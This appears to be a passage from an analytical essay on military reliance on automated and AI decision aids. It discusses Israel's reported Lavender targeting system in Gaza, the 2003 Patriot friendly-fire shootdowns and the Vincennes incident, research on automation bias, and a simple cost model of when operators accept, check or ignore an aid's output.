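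Officers entered the names in the tracking system and waited for an alert. Permission to bomb also depended on how many civilians the strike was likely to kill. Sources said that in the early weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Software estimated how many people were in a house from the number who lived there before the war and the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. The army sometimes bombed the house hours after the alert, when the man had gone elsewhere. The sources said the army also stopped its usual check on whom a strike had killed when the target was junior.

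Without that check, officers could keep relying on the system. Participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues lost confidence in a good model when they saw it make mistakes, but an officer who never learns who died in the house cannot notice when Lavender is wrong.

### The arithmetic of the list

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours; at ten minutes each, they take about 6,200. The fullest later account, Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024), reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. If a hundred of them were on duty at any time and did only reviews, they could have spent ten minutes on each person on the list in under three days, or five hours on each in about eleven weeks.

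If 10 percent of the whole list was wrong, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This is not a count of deaths, because not everyone on the list was struck. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, including both people and structures, and the list was much longer than that. The 3,700 also excludes the relatives and neighbours who died when the air force bombed people Lavender had marked correctly.

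The 10 percent figure measures what a reviewer needs to know, which is how often a person on the list doesn't belong there, but it is uncertain. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and the result would apply only to the threshold and the definition of a Hamas member in use at the time. Abraham mentions no new sample for the days when officers lowered the threshold.

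Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of the time needed to catch each error. If a ten-minute review had caught half of the 3,700 errors, the extra 6,000 hours of work would have taken 1,850 people off the list, at a little over three hours of an analyst's time for each.

### The military's reply and the later accounts

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, which had also published the officers' allegations, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF (2024) later published a longer statement of its rules, updated in October 2026. Under these rules, an analyst must independently examine what the tools suggest, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational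 commander then decides whether to strike, and the expected harm to civilians must be assessed separately each time. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for choosing a target.

Much of the IDF's account describes what officers should do. Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, points out in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Elliott thinks the IDF's account is compatible with that of the unnamed officers, because the IDF describes the process as its planners designed it and the officers describe how people used it in the first weeks of the war.

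It is harder to accept the denial that any system predicts who is a militant. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. He said his unit had used it in Gaza in 2021 and that humans set the threshold. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. Three people familiar with Lavender also described its scores to The Washington Post.

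We can't infer from the existence of scores how long anyone spent checking them. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or what other intelligence was used with them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the account of reviews lasting seconds is probably wrong. Cox, a former military lawyer, warned in a published reply to Elliott against treating unnamed sources' claims as established. Abraham's sources also disagree about dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, but others said the army approved the unchecked use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in.

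The Washington Post's sources partly support the first account, but they describe much more variation. Vetting a suggestion from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate a Lavender prediction. When the war began, the requirement fell to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times analysts had to confirm only that the target was male. That person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but added that "they sometimes cut all the work". If these accounts are right, some checks were very brief, but this was not the practice everywhere or throughout the war.

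In interviews with a social scientist, Israeli reserve officers also described a good deal of distrust. They said that analysts wanted an explanation they could defend to a superior, and had abandoned many systems because they did not trust the rankings. One developer found that analysts accepted a suggestion more readily when they could see that an intelligence officer they respected had already looked at it, and started from scratch when they thought it came from the model alone. The rejection view predicts this behaviour, yet the main evidence for over-reliance comes from the same army.

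The social scientist used the interviews to examine why an army would need software that makes fine distinctions for a bombing campaign that looked indiscriminate, a puzzle the resulting article calls the October paradox. The article proposes that Israeli procedures required a separate justification for each target, and AI helped analysts produce thousands of them. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, similarly argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If so, a system that never misidentified anyone could have contributed to much the same destruction, because a bomb that kills a real militant at home may also kill his family. Reviewers might then approve targets quickly mainly to complete the file, whatever they thought of the system.

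### Three reasons to approve in 20 seconds

An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds may trust the machine too much, may lack the time to do more, or may have been told that 20 seconds is enough. Commentators often treat these explanations together. Noah Sylvia's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, attributes the reported haste to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Dorsey and Bo's legal analysis, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), discusses how cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight. But the explanations call for different remedies. Training officers to question the software will achieve little if they already doubt it and have orders to proceed.

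| Explanation | What review records would show if it were right | What the sources from Gaza describe |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological deference | Officers approve quickly even when they have time and permission to check, and miss errors that the available data would reveal | Confidence in Lavender, alongside knowledge of its error rate |
| Time pressure | Reviews get longer when the queue shrinks or more staff arrive | Constant demands for targets, but lower thresholds on slow days |
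| An order | Reviews get shorter from a particular date, for whole categories of target | Permission about two weeks into the war, covering junior targets |

B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He was deliberately comparing two fallible judges, and he knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. Automation bias is usually less deliberate. But B. also said that checks became shorter after staff found that Lavender was usually right, and automation bias could have developed that way. The army could have tested this by adding names it knew to be wrong to the queue, giving some reviewers extra time and comparing how many errors each group caught. Experiments, including some on Israeli personnel, can test deference more directly, because researchers control what people are told and how long they have.

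Deference to machines is an even less convincing explanation for what senior commanders did. According to The Washington Post, they were not usually told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander who doesn't know that software produced a recommendation may trust the analysts too much, but can't be approving it because it came from a machine.

The evidence of time pressure is stronger. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time, which would have left each about 17 minutes per target. Elliott doubts that they could have reviewed the targets diligently at that rate. Cox replies that not every target needs a lawyer's review. Those strikes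 came before the reported permission to adopt Lavender's lists, so the haste did not begin with that permission.

Some people also defend the system by citing time pressure. Neustein (2026), in *Global demand for Israel to finish the Gaza war*, argues that outside demands for a quick end to the war forced Israel to automate. But the officers described pressure from their own superiors, and their behavior on slow days suggests that lack of time was not the main problem. B. said that when too few people scored above the threshold, they lowered the threshold for attack. Another officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. If reviewers had been rushing only because the queue was too long, they should have taken longer over each review on slow days, but officers used the time to find more targets. The crews in the Patriot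 shootdowns of 2003 had no such spare time, since they had to decide while an apparent missile was approaching.

An order to accept Lavender's output fits more of the testimony. The sources gave the order an approximate date and linked it to the sample of several hundred people. They said they were in effect told to treat Lavender's judgement as an order, with no duty to check its reasons. Such an order also explains why officers treated junior and senior targets differently. One source defended the distinction, saying that verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but that the army should accept the machine's margin of error for a junior militant. The Washington Post separately reported another rule change, which reduced the number of human sources required from two to one. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if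 things were going wrong, the cause was bad human rules, not malfunctioning machines.

This explanation has weaknesses too. Abraham quotes no written order, and the IDF maintains that its regulations forbid what the officers describe. An order also doesn't easily explain why poorly trained soldiers skipped corroboration, which sounds more like bad supervision. Still, the public evidence supports an order, combined with demands for more targets, better than it supports a purely psychological explanation. Trust in the machine mattered, but it may have had its largest effect on whoever senior decided that 90 percent was good enough.

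Soldiers who rely on AI under such an order can still be over-relying on it. An error rate of 10 percent is hard to defend when a mistake may lead to the bombing of an occupied house and three hours of an analyst's time might have prevented that mistake.

If an order was the main cause, Gaza is weaker evidence that soldiers elsewhere will stop checking on their own. Another army could use similar software, require ten minutes of review for every name and record how long each review took. It would still have to handle the volume of targets, and the evidence about volume is the part of the case for over-reliance that depends least on anonymous testimony. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. Suppose analysts had once spent 40 hours on each target. The same 2,000 hours a year, spread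 over 36,500 targets, would allow about three minutes for each. In his book, Sariel called humans a bottleneck in approving targets as well as in finding them, although he wrote that humans would still decide whether to attack. An army with such software can hire many more reviewers, leave most of the suggestions unused or shorten the review. Shortening the review is the easiest of these, and the only one that keeps all the speed the army built the system for.

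## The view that doctrine and training decide

People who hold the third view think that permissions, default settings and training explain most of how soldiers treat automation. They see no general military tendency either to reject machines or to obey them. According to the officers in Gaza, for example, soldiers spent less time reviewing Lavender's suggestions once the army allowed shorter reviews. On this view, crews drilled to act fast and trust the software will rely on it too much, but crews who must identify every contact themselves may rely too little on similar equipment.

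Kahn and colleagues base their version of this argument on Patriot and Aegis, which can both launch a missile in defence without waiting for a human. They argue that the Army nevertheless leaned towards the machine's decisions with Patriot, while the Navy leaned towards the human's with Aegis. They also discuss individual users and technical design, so they do not claim that organisations explain everything.

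### Similar functions, different habits

| Task | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Sailors identify each contact, or activate rules by which the software does it | The crew identifies each contact, or switches to automatic identification |
| Recommendation | The software picks out threats and notifies the crew, who decide whether to fire | In semi-automatic mode, the software picks out and ranks threats, and the crew decides whether to fire |
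| Engagement | Under a special setting, the software fires at contacts that meet set conditions unless someone stops it | In automatic mode, the software fires at contacts that meet set conditions unless someone stops it |

On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training documents stress that the people on watch are responsible. Army guidance from 2002, by contrast, made automatic engagement Patriot's default and noted that a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide.

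Doctrine can favor human decisions without being cautious. The 1991 Navy manual that warned crews about faulty identification equipment also told them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. A Patriot crew later made the same assumption about a British aircraft.

The two systems also differ more than the table suggests. An Aegis crew can activate separate rules for separate tasks, such as sending identification queries only within a chosen area. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where operators can influence the software. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years. If he is right, some of the Army's reliance on Patriot's automation came from the system's design.

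### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Patriot's automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and the software is more likely to misidentify objects, so when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrive too fast for a human to control each step of the response. Hawley recalls that the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and began to trust the automatic mode more than it should have. Patriot's record was already mixed. Crews had told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, and outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit. A software timing error had also let a Scud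 hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. After the war, the Army reduced both the training and the experience level of its crews.

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence, and he urged the Army to be careful with the automatic mode. He says his warning had no effect. About twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

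This history supports the third view better than the comparison with the Navy does, because it concerns one service and one weapon, and crews went from avoiding the automatic mode to relying on it after a single war. But besides the change in doctrine, Patriot crews had been given a new job, shooting down ballistic missiles, that they could not do without a good deal of automation.

### The shootdowns of 2003

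In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. An identification query brought no reply, and they fired. Both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died (Ministry of Defence, *Operations in Iraq*).

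The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery might still have recognised the aircraft by a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace around them.

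The query was not an independent check, because the software already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The silence therefore gave the crew no evidence beyond the symbol. Better evidence would have come from headquarters or from waiting. British investigators thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

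It is uncertain how long the crew could have waited. According to the British account, they had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters for the third view because training can teach a crew to use a minute well, but it helps much less when they have only ten seconds.

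Accounts of the battery's mode also conflict. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were firing automatically unless a human overrode them. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British investigators, who had witness statements from both countries, describe a crew that decided to engage and then launched, which fits semi-automatic mode better. In either mode, the crew followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the American inquiry's finding that they had fired in perceived self-defence and in line with existing procedures. The inquiry found no negligence.

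Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to the official findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was protecting. Each report made the other units more confident that the aircraft was a missile.

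The two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding explains in *Machine Failing* that when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. The same fault could therefore mislead both batteries at once, whereas independent errors would rarely coincide.

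After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had already tried to put humans back in control by having units keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could track in automatic mode but could not fire. According to Hawley, when the false missile appeared, the officer directing the battle told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

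The official summary says instead that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. On either account the officers trusted a false track, but on Hawley's they also misunderstood what lifting their own safeguard would do. An Army board recommended that the officer who gave the order be reprimanded for not stopping the engagement after launch, but Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

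### Rote drills and rare missiles

The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Crews practised procedures until they could pass an evaluation, but had little practice working out whether the software was wrong. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training never covered this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

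The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, likewise found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. It thought this approach would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in thirty days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

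Two of the eleven engagements by American units, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,500. A crew could watch friendly aircraft for weeks without seeing a mistake and reasonably conclude that the software was almost perfect. If Iraq had fired ninety ballistic missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, only about 2 percent of its engagements would have been against friendly aircraft.

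The same base-rate problem led the Stark's operator to mute an alarm. Patriot crews probably responded differently because, unlike that operator, they seldom met a false alarm in service and their instructors did not show them any. Instructors can expose crews to false alarms by adding false tracks to exercises, which supports the third view.

But firing doctrine and training were only one of eight contributory factors that the British investigators listed for the loss of the Tornado. Others included the transponder fault, the route the aircraft had to follow and a broad definition of anti-radiation missiles that covered models from all over the world. The investigators thought the Army should have based that definition on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

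### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission for each engagement, which would often have taken too long to get against a ballistic missile. In less than two weeks Patriot had gone from firing too readily to being, in Hawley's words, "out of the fight". It made no further launches in that campaign, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas it protected. Commanders imposed this restraint, which could be called disuse or sensible caution, and the crews' own trust in the software had little to do with it.

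The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting named Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that under this setting an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. The Army also tried out a larger command post for Patriot battalions, similar in concept to the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought that two people in a van could safely run an air battle.

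Requiring operators to click their approval does not guarantee that they have thought about the decision. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, define positive human control as a decision to shoot, or not to shoot, that rests on conscious problem-solving. An operator who approves a shot only because the software recommends it would not meet that standard. They quote the Defense Science Board's advice that crews should train on confusing scenarios that include events they were not briefed on.

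The Army found it harder to change training than to change the software. During a later field test of upgraded Patriot software, Hawley's team saw crews complete their scheduled training without reaching the required performance. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, like those of 2003, were still "all-too-frequent". The team then demonstrated training based on repeated, deliberate practice under expert instructors, with good results. Units could afterwards buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part. The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, J. Michael Gilmore, later concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

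By 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot could be wrong. It had added more oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it had not made the courses much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In later tests, crews repeated the old errors when events did not follow the script.

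Hawley had also become more doubtful that training could solve the problem. He wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, since people are bad at staying alert for hours and then intervening correctly within seconds. This is a serious difficulty for the third view. Doctrine can quickly change who has to press the button, but if Hawley is right, there may be no realistic amount of training that ensures that person makes a real decision.

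He did not conclude that crews should always approve each shot. In a mass attack, a crew that did so could be overwhelmed. If twelve missiles arrived within a minute and each decision took ten seconds, the crew could deal with only six. An army therefore has to choose its settings for the attack it expects, and its expectation may be wrong.

### What the Vincennes crew could see

Aegis is supposed to show what happens when a service favours human judgement. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and climbed towards it. Aegis recorded the climb correctly, but the crew reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacking fighter might, and identified it as an Iranian F-14. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

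If the crew saw the right answer and preferred their own, they distrusted the system. Ding's alternative explanation begins with how the Navy bought the software. Military software projects usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which the buyer fixed the requirements, the contractor built to them, and operators tried the system near the end, when changing the design was expensive. Ding argues that this process leaves operators with confusing displays and known faults.

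The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. An operator who read 9,000 feet, looked at something else and then read 11,000 had to remember the first figure to know that the aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, told Ding that he had pushed for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it. Jaffe also recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours.

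A second possible cause is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. On this account, the crew's mistake came from believing the computer. Others think sailors misread the airliner's decreasing distance from the ship as decreasing altitude.

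Jaffe's recollection comes long after the disaster, and nobody can show that an indicator would have stopped the captain from firing. The crew had only about four minutes, in the middle of a battle, and they had reason to fear an attack. But some of Ding's evidence does not depend on hindsight, because Congress's auditors finished their interviews for a report on Aegis testing months before the shootdown. They found that crews in the tests could often work out when a threat would appear and from which direction, so the tests revealed little about how people would read the display under pressure.

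Each of these explanations makes distrust a less likely cause, and Aegis may not have given the crew any advice to reject. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, whereas Ding describes correct altitude data from which the crew could have inferred that it was civilian. Either way, the case is weak evidence that the Navy habitually overruled machines.

Ding applies the same argument to Patriot. The Army and the contractor Raytheon knew about its identification problems long before 2003, and Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. If the British investigators are right that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, Ding's argument goes too far in that case. It is more convincing for the F/A-18, because the crews had no obvious way to tell that two radars had together produced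 a false missile track.

Poor design can also lead to disuse. Ding's cases include the destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017 after confusion over its touch-screen steering. Ten sailors died. Although no doctrine called for distrust of the touch screen, operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled it to avoid moving the rudder by accident.

### Using the record to predict

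The older record includes both disuse, as with ALIS and the Stark, and over-reliance, as with Patriot in 2003, so it cannot by itself support a forecast of either for AI aids. Counting the cases would not show which is more likely, because they arose under different conditions and the new aids will be used under different conditions again.

Asking about those conditions is more useful. Before 2003 an observer could have learned that Patriot's default mode was automatic, that crews trained without examples of its known mistakes, and that friendly aircraft would vastly outnumber missiles. Hawley had much of this information in 1992 and drew the right conclusion. He cautions that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with a system but very poor at predicting how many or when. Ding's work adds the question of whether the display lets users under pressure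 see what they need to disagree with the software.

For an AI decision aid, the equivalent facts would include whether a recommendation goes ahead unless someone objects, whether exercises contain wrong recommendations, and how long people stay in the job. A forecast based on these facts might also have to change quickly. Patriot's rules changed twice in eleven days without requiring a software rewrite.

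The evidence for this view is limited and comes mainly from two systems with different missions. Patriot units in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, was in a gun battle near a civilian air route. The services may therefore have differed partly because they expected to shoot at different things, and their doctrine may have followed from that. The accidents are few, happened fifteen years apart, and are known because people died. Kahn and colleagues infer the Navy's preference for human judgement largely from staffing and training documents, which do not record how often sailors overruled Aegis or were right to do so.

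Recent accidents have not settled the question. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* (2026) reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Army crews made the same error in 2003, but the Navy supposedly relies less on automation than the Army does. In early March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, whose crews all survived. Days later, accounts still differed over whether a Patriot battery or a fighter jet had fired.

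## Whether machine learning removes the causes of disuse

The three views first disagree on whether soldiers' reasons for not using older automation still apply to machine-learning aids. Most of those reasons were false alarms, bad data, double entry, slow software and poor fit to the task. Machine learning weakens some of these causes and leaves others largely unchanged. It may even reverse the effect of false alarms, because people lose trust in software when they see its mistakes, and many of the newer aids' mistakes are hard to see.

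### Errors that nobody discovers

When a missile alarm sounded on the USS Stark and no missile came, the operator knew within minutes that the alarm had been false. Some machine-learning errors are just as obvious. An analyst who sees that software has drawn a yellow box around a tree will learn to doubt the boxes. Even with machine learning, most warnings of a rare threat will be false. But a wrong target recommendation may never be discovered, as may have happened in Gaza after the Israeli army reportedly stopped checking whom its strikes on junior targets had killed.

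Suppose the software recommends 100 targets and ten are wrong. If analysts later investigate only ten of the 100, chosen at random, they will find one error on average. If they assume the rest were correct, they will think the software is right 99 percent of the time, when it is actually right 90 percent of the time. They can make this mistake without any psychological tendency to defer to machines.

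As developers improve a model, its remaining errors may also become harder to spot. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. Project Maven's early software once labelled a cloud as a school bus, which anyone could see was wrong. A later model might label a farmer's lorry as a military one, and an analyst looking at the same blurred image might well agree.

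Omissions are even harder to discover. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a training exercise in which an AI system watched a hotel's surveillance cameras for members of the opposing team. One left by a side exit with head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera's images below others with more confident matches. An analyst went back to the footage only after another sensor suggested that the person had left, and then recognised their uneven walk. Without the second sensor, the team would have had no reason to doubt the software. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, fears that commanders will increasingly approve the one option they are shown without knowing what the software filtered out.

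When users don't see an aid's errors, they have one less reason to distrust it, but other reasons remain. The Israeli analysts didn't need to catch the software in a mistake before they abandoned rankings they couldn't explain to a superior. Armies can also look for errors, as the Israeli army reportedly did when it checked a sample of Lavender's selections. Whether users learn of an aid's mistakes therefore depends partly on whether anyone is assigned to find them, which supports the view that doctrine and training determine how much people rely on the aid.

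### Bad data, slow software and poor fit

Machine learning does not correct bad data, and it can make the errors harder to notice. F-35 maintainers could see that a part was sound when ALIS had no record of it. A model trained on the same records might instead forecast that the part will last another 200 hours, which nobody can confirm by looking at it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 medical article, describes a similar risk with unfamiliar data. A usually reliable system may make a confident but wrong prediction about a kind of case that was absent from its training data, and a busy clinician may not question it.

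In war, the enemy will deliberately supply unfamiliar data. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew the other side's strikes away from real equipment. Crews who discovered they had been bombing decoys might well stop trusting their software, which is one way disuse could suddenly return.

Double entry should become less of a problem because software can now read a report and fill in a form, and Maven is replacing several separate systems. However, much of this improvement comes from joining systems, which does not require machine learning. The tanker planners in Qatar, for example, gave up their whiteboard for Jigsaw, a fairly conventional program.

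Users of DCGS-A and ALIS complained about waiting for the software, whereas a fast AI tool can produce more than its users have time to check. Checking then causes the delay, and superiors who want quicker results will press reviewers to hurry.

Language models may fit some tasks better than older software because users can ask for what they want in ordinary English. But they do not change incentives like those that led the Army mechanics to make token timesheet entries.

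### Scores, opacity and new versions

Many machine-learning aids attach a confidence score to each output. Like the reliability display in the Canadian rifle-aid experiments, this score could help people decide when to trust the aid, but only if it is accurate. About nine in ten detections scored at 90 percent should be correct. If only seven in ten are, analysts who trust the score will check too few detections.

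Talbert argues that scores also anchor judgement, so that an analyst who sees a high number before studying the image tends to agree with it. Talbert proposes showing the software's recommendation first and the score only after the analyst has recorded an opinion. This would take some extra time and solve only part of the problem, because the recommendation can influence the analyst too.

Opacity can cause either disuse or over-reliance. Someone who must justify a decision may refuse to use a model with no written rules to cite. Someone who wants to check the model's answer may have to redo the whole task, and will be tempted to skip the check. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favoured narrow uses because operators still have a fairly good intuition of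 what the results should look like.

Models also change too often for users to follow easily. An analyst may learn over months that the software works well in desert and poorly in woodland, and then a retrained version reverses the pattern. The analyst's experience is now misleading, even if the new version is better on average. Planners can also lose a familiar model for political reasons. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was working to replace models made by Anthropic, which it had declared a supply-chain risk, while military planners in the Middle East were still using them. Users might distrust a good replacement because it is new, or trust a worse one because the old model was reliable.

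### The accuracy paradox

If people reject software because it makes mistakes, more accurate software should reduce disuse, but it may also make people check its output less. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), by the health-informatics researchers Lyell and Coiera, reports that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied, a finding quoted by Kahn and colleagues. Pfaff's *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because less reliable systems prompt people to pay attention.

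The less accurate aids behind this finding also varied in accuracy over time, so their users may have stayed alert because they had seen a period of frequent errors, not because average accuracy was lower. People can miss a larger share of a more accurate aid's errors and still make fewer mistakes overall. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases and its users miss 80 percent of its errors, fewer than one error per 100 cases gets through, compared with six for an aid that is wrong 20 times in 100 and whose users miss 30 percent. The more accurate aid is still much safer, unless its rare errors do far more harm or an enemy learns how to cause them.

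Lyell and Coiera's review also found automation bias in people doing a single task, although many specialists had thought it occurred only when people were doing several at once. They found 890 papers and included 40, six of them from health care. The single tasks in which the bias appeared typically involved diagnosis, and the machine's answer was hard to verify. Deciding whether a phone's owner is a militant is that kind of task, so an analyst with only one job to do might still over-rely on the software. The evidence is uneven, however, because few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

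*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on doctors' prescribing software. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and followed some alerts that were wrong, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions made these mistakes more common. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. An army that discarded such an aid to prevent automation bias might therefore make more errors.

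### Accepting, checking or ignoring

A simple model can show why the same person might accept one aid's advice, check another's and ignore a third. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an operator can do one of three things and picks the cheapest:

- Accept the output unchecked, at an average cost of pL, where p is the chance that the output is wrong and L is what a wrong output costs the operator.
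- Check it, at an average cost of c + pm. The check always costs c, and if it reveals an error, the operator does the task by hand at a cost of m.
- Ignore the aid and do the task by hand, at a cost of m.

If we measure every cost in minutes of work, four cases come out as follows.

| Case | p | L | c | m | Accept | Check | By hand | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right, easy to check | 0.1 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 6 | 13 | 30 | Accept |
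| Often wrong, easy to check | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 30 | Check |
| Often wrong, hard to check, easy by hand | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 | Ignore |
| Second case under time pressure | 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 60 | Accept |

The first two cases reproduce part of the accuracy paradox without any psychological bias. If checks are perfect, an operator who checks an aid that is wrong half the time lets no errors through. If developers cut the error rate to 10 percent, the operator stops checking, and ten errors in every 100 outputs get through. The operator is still better off, because the average time lost falls from 25 minutes to 6. With these values of L, c and m, accepting outputs unchecked loses the least time whenever the aid is wrong less than a third of the time.

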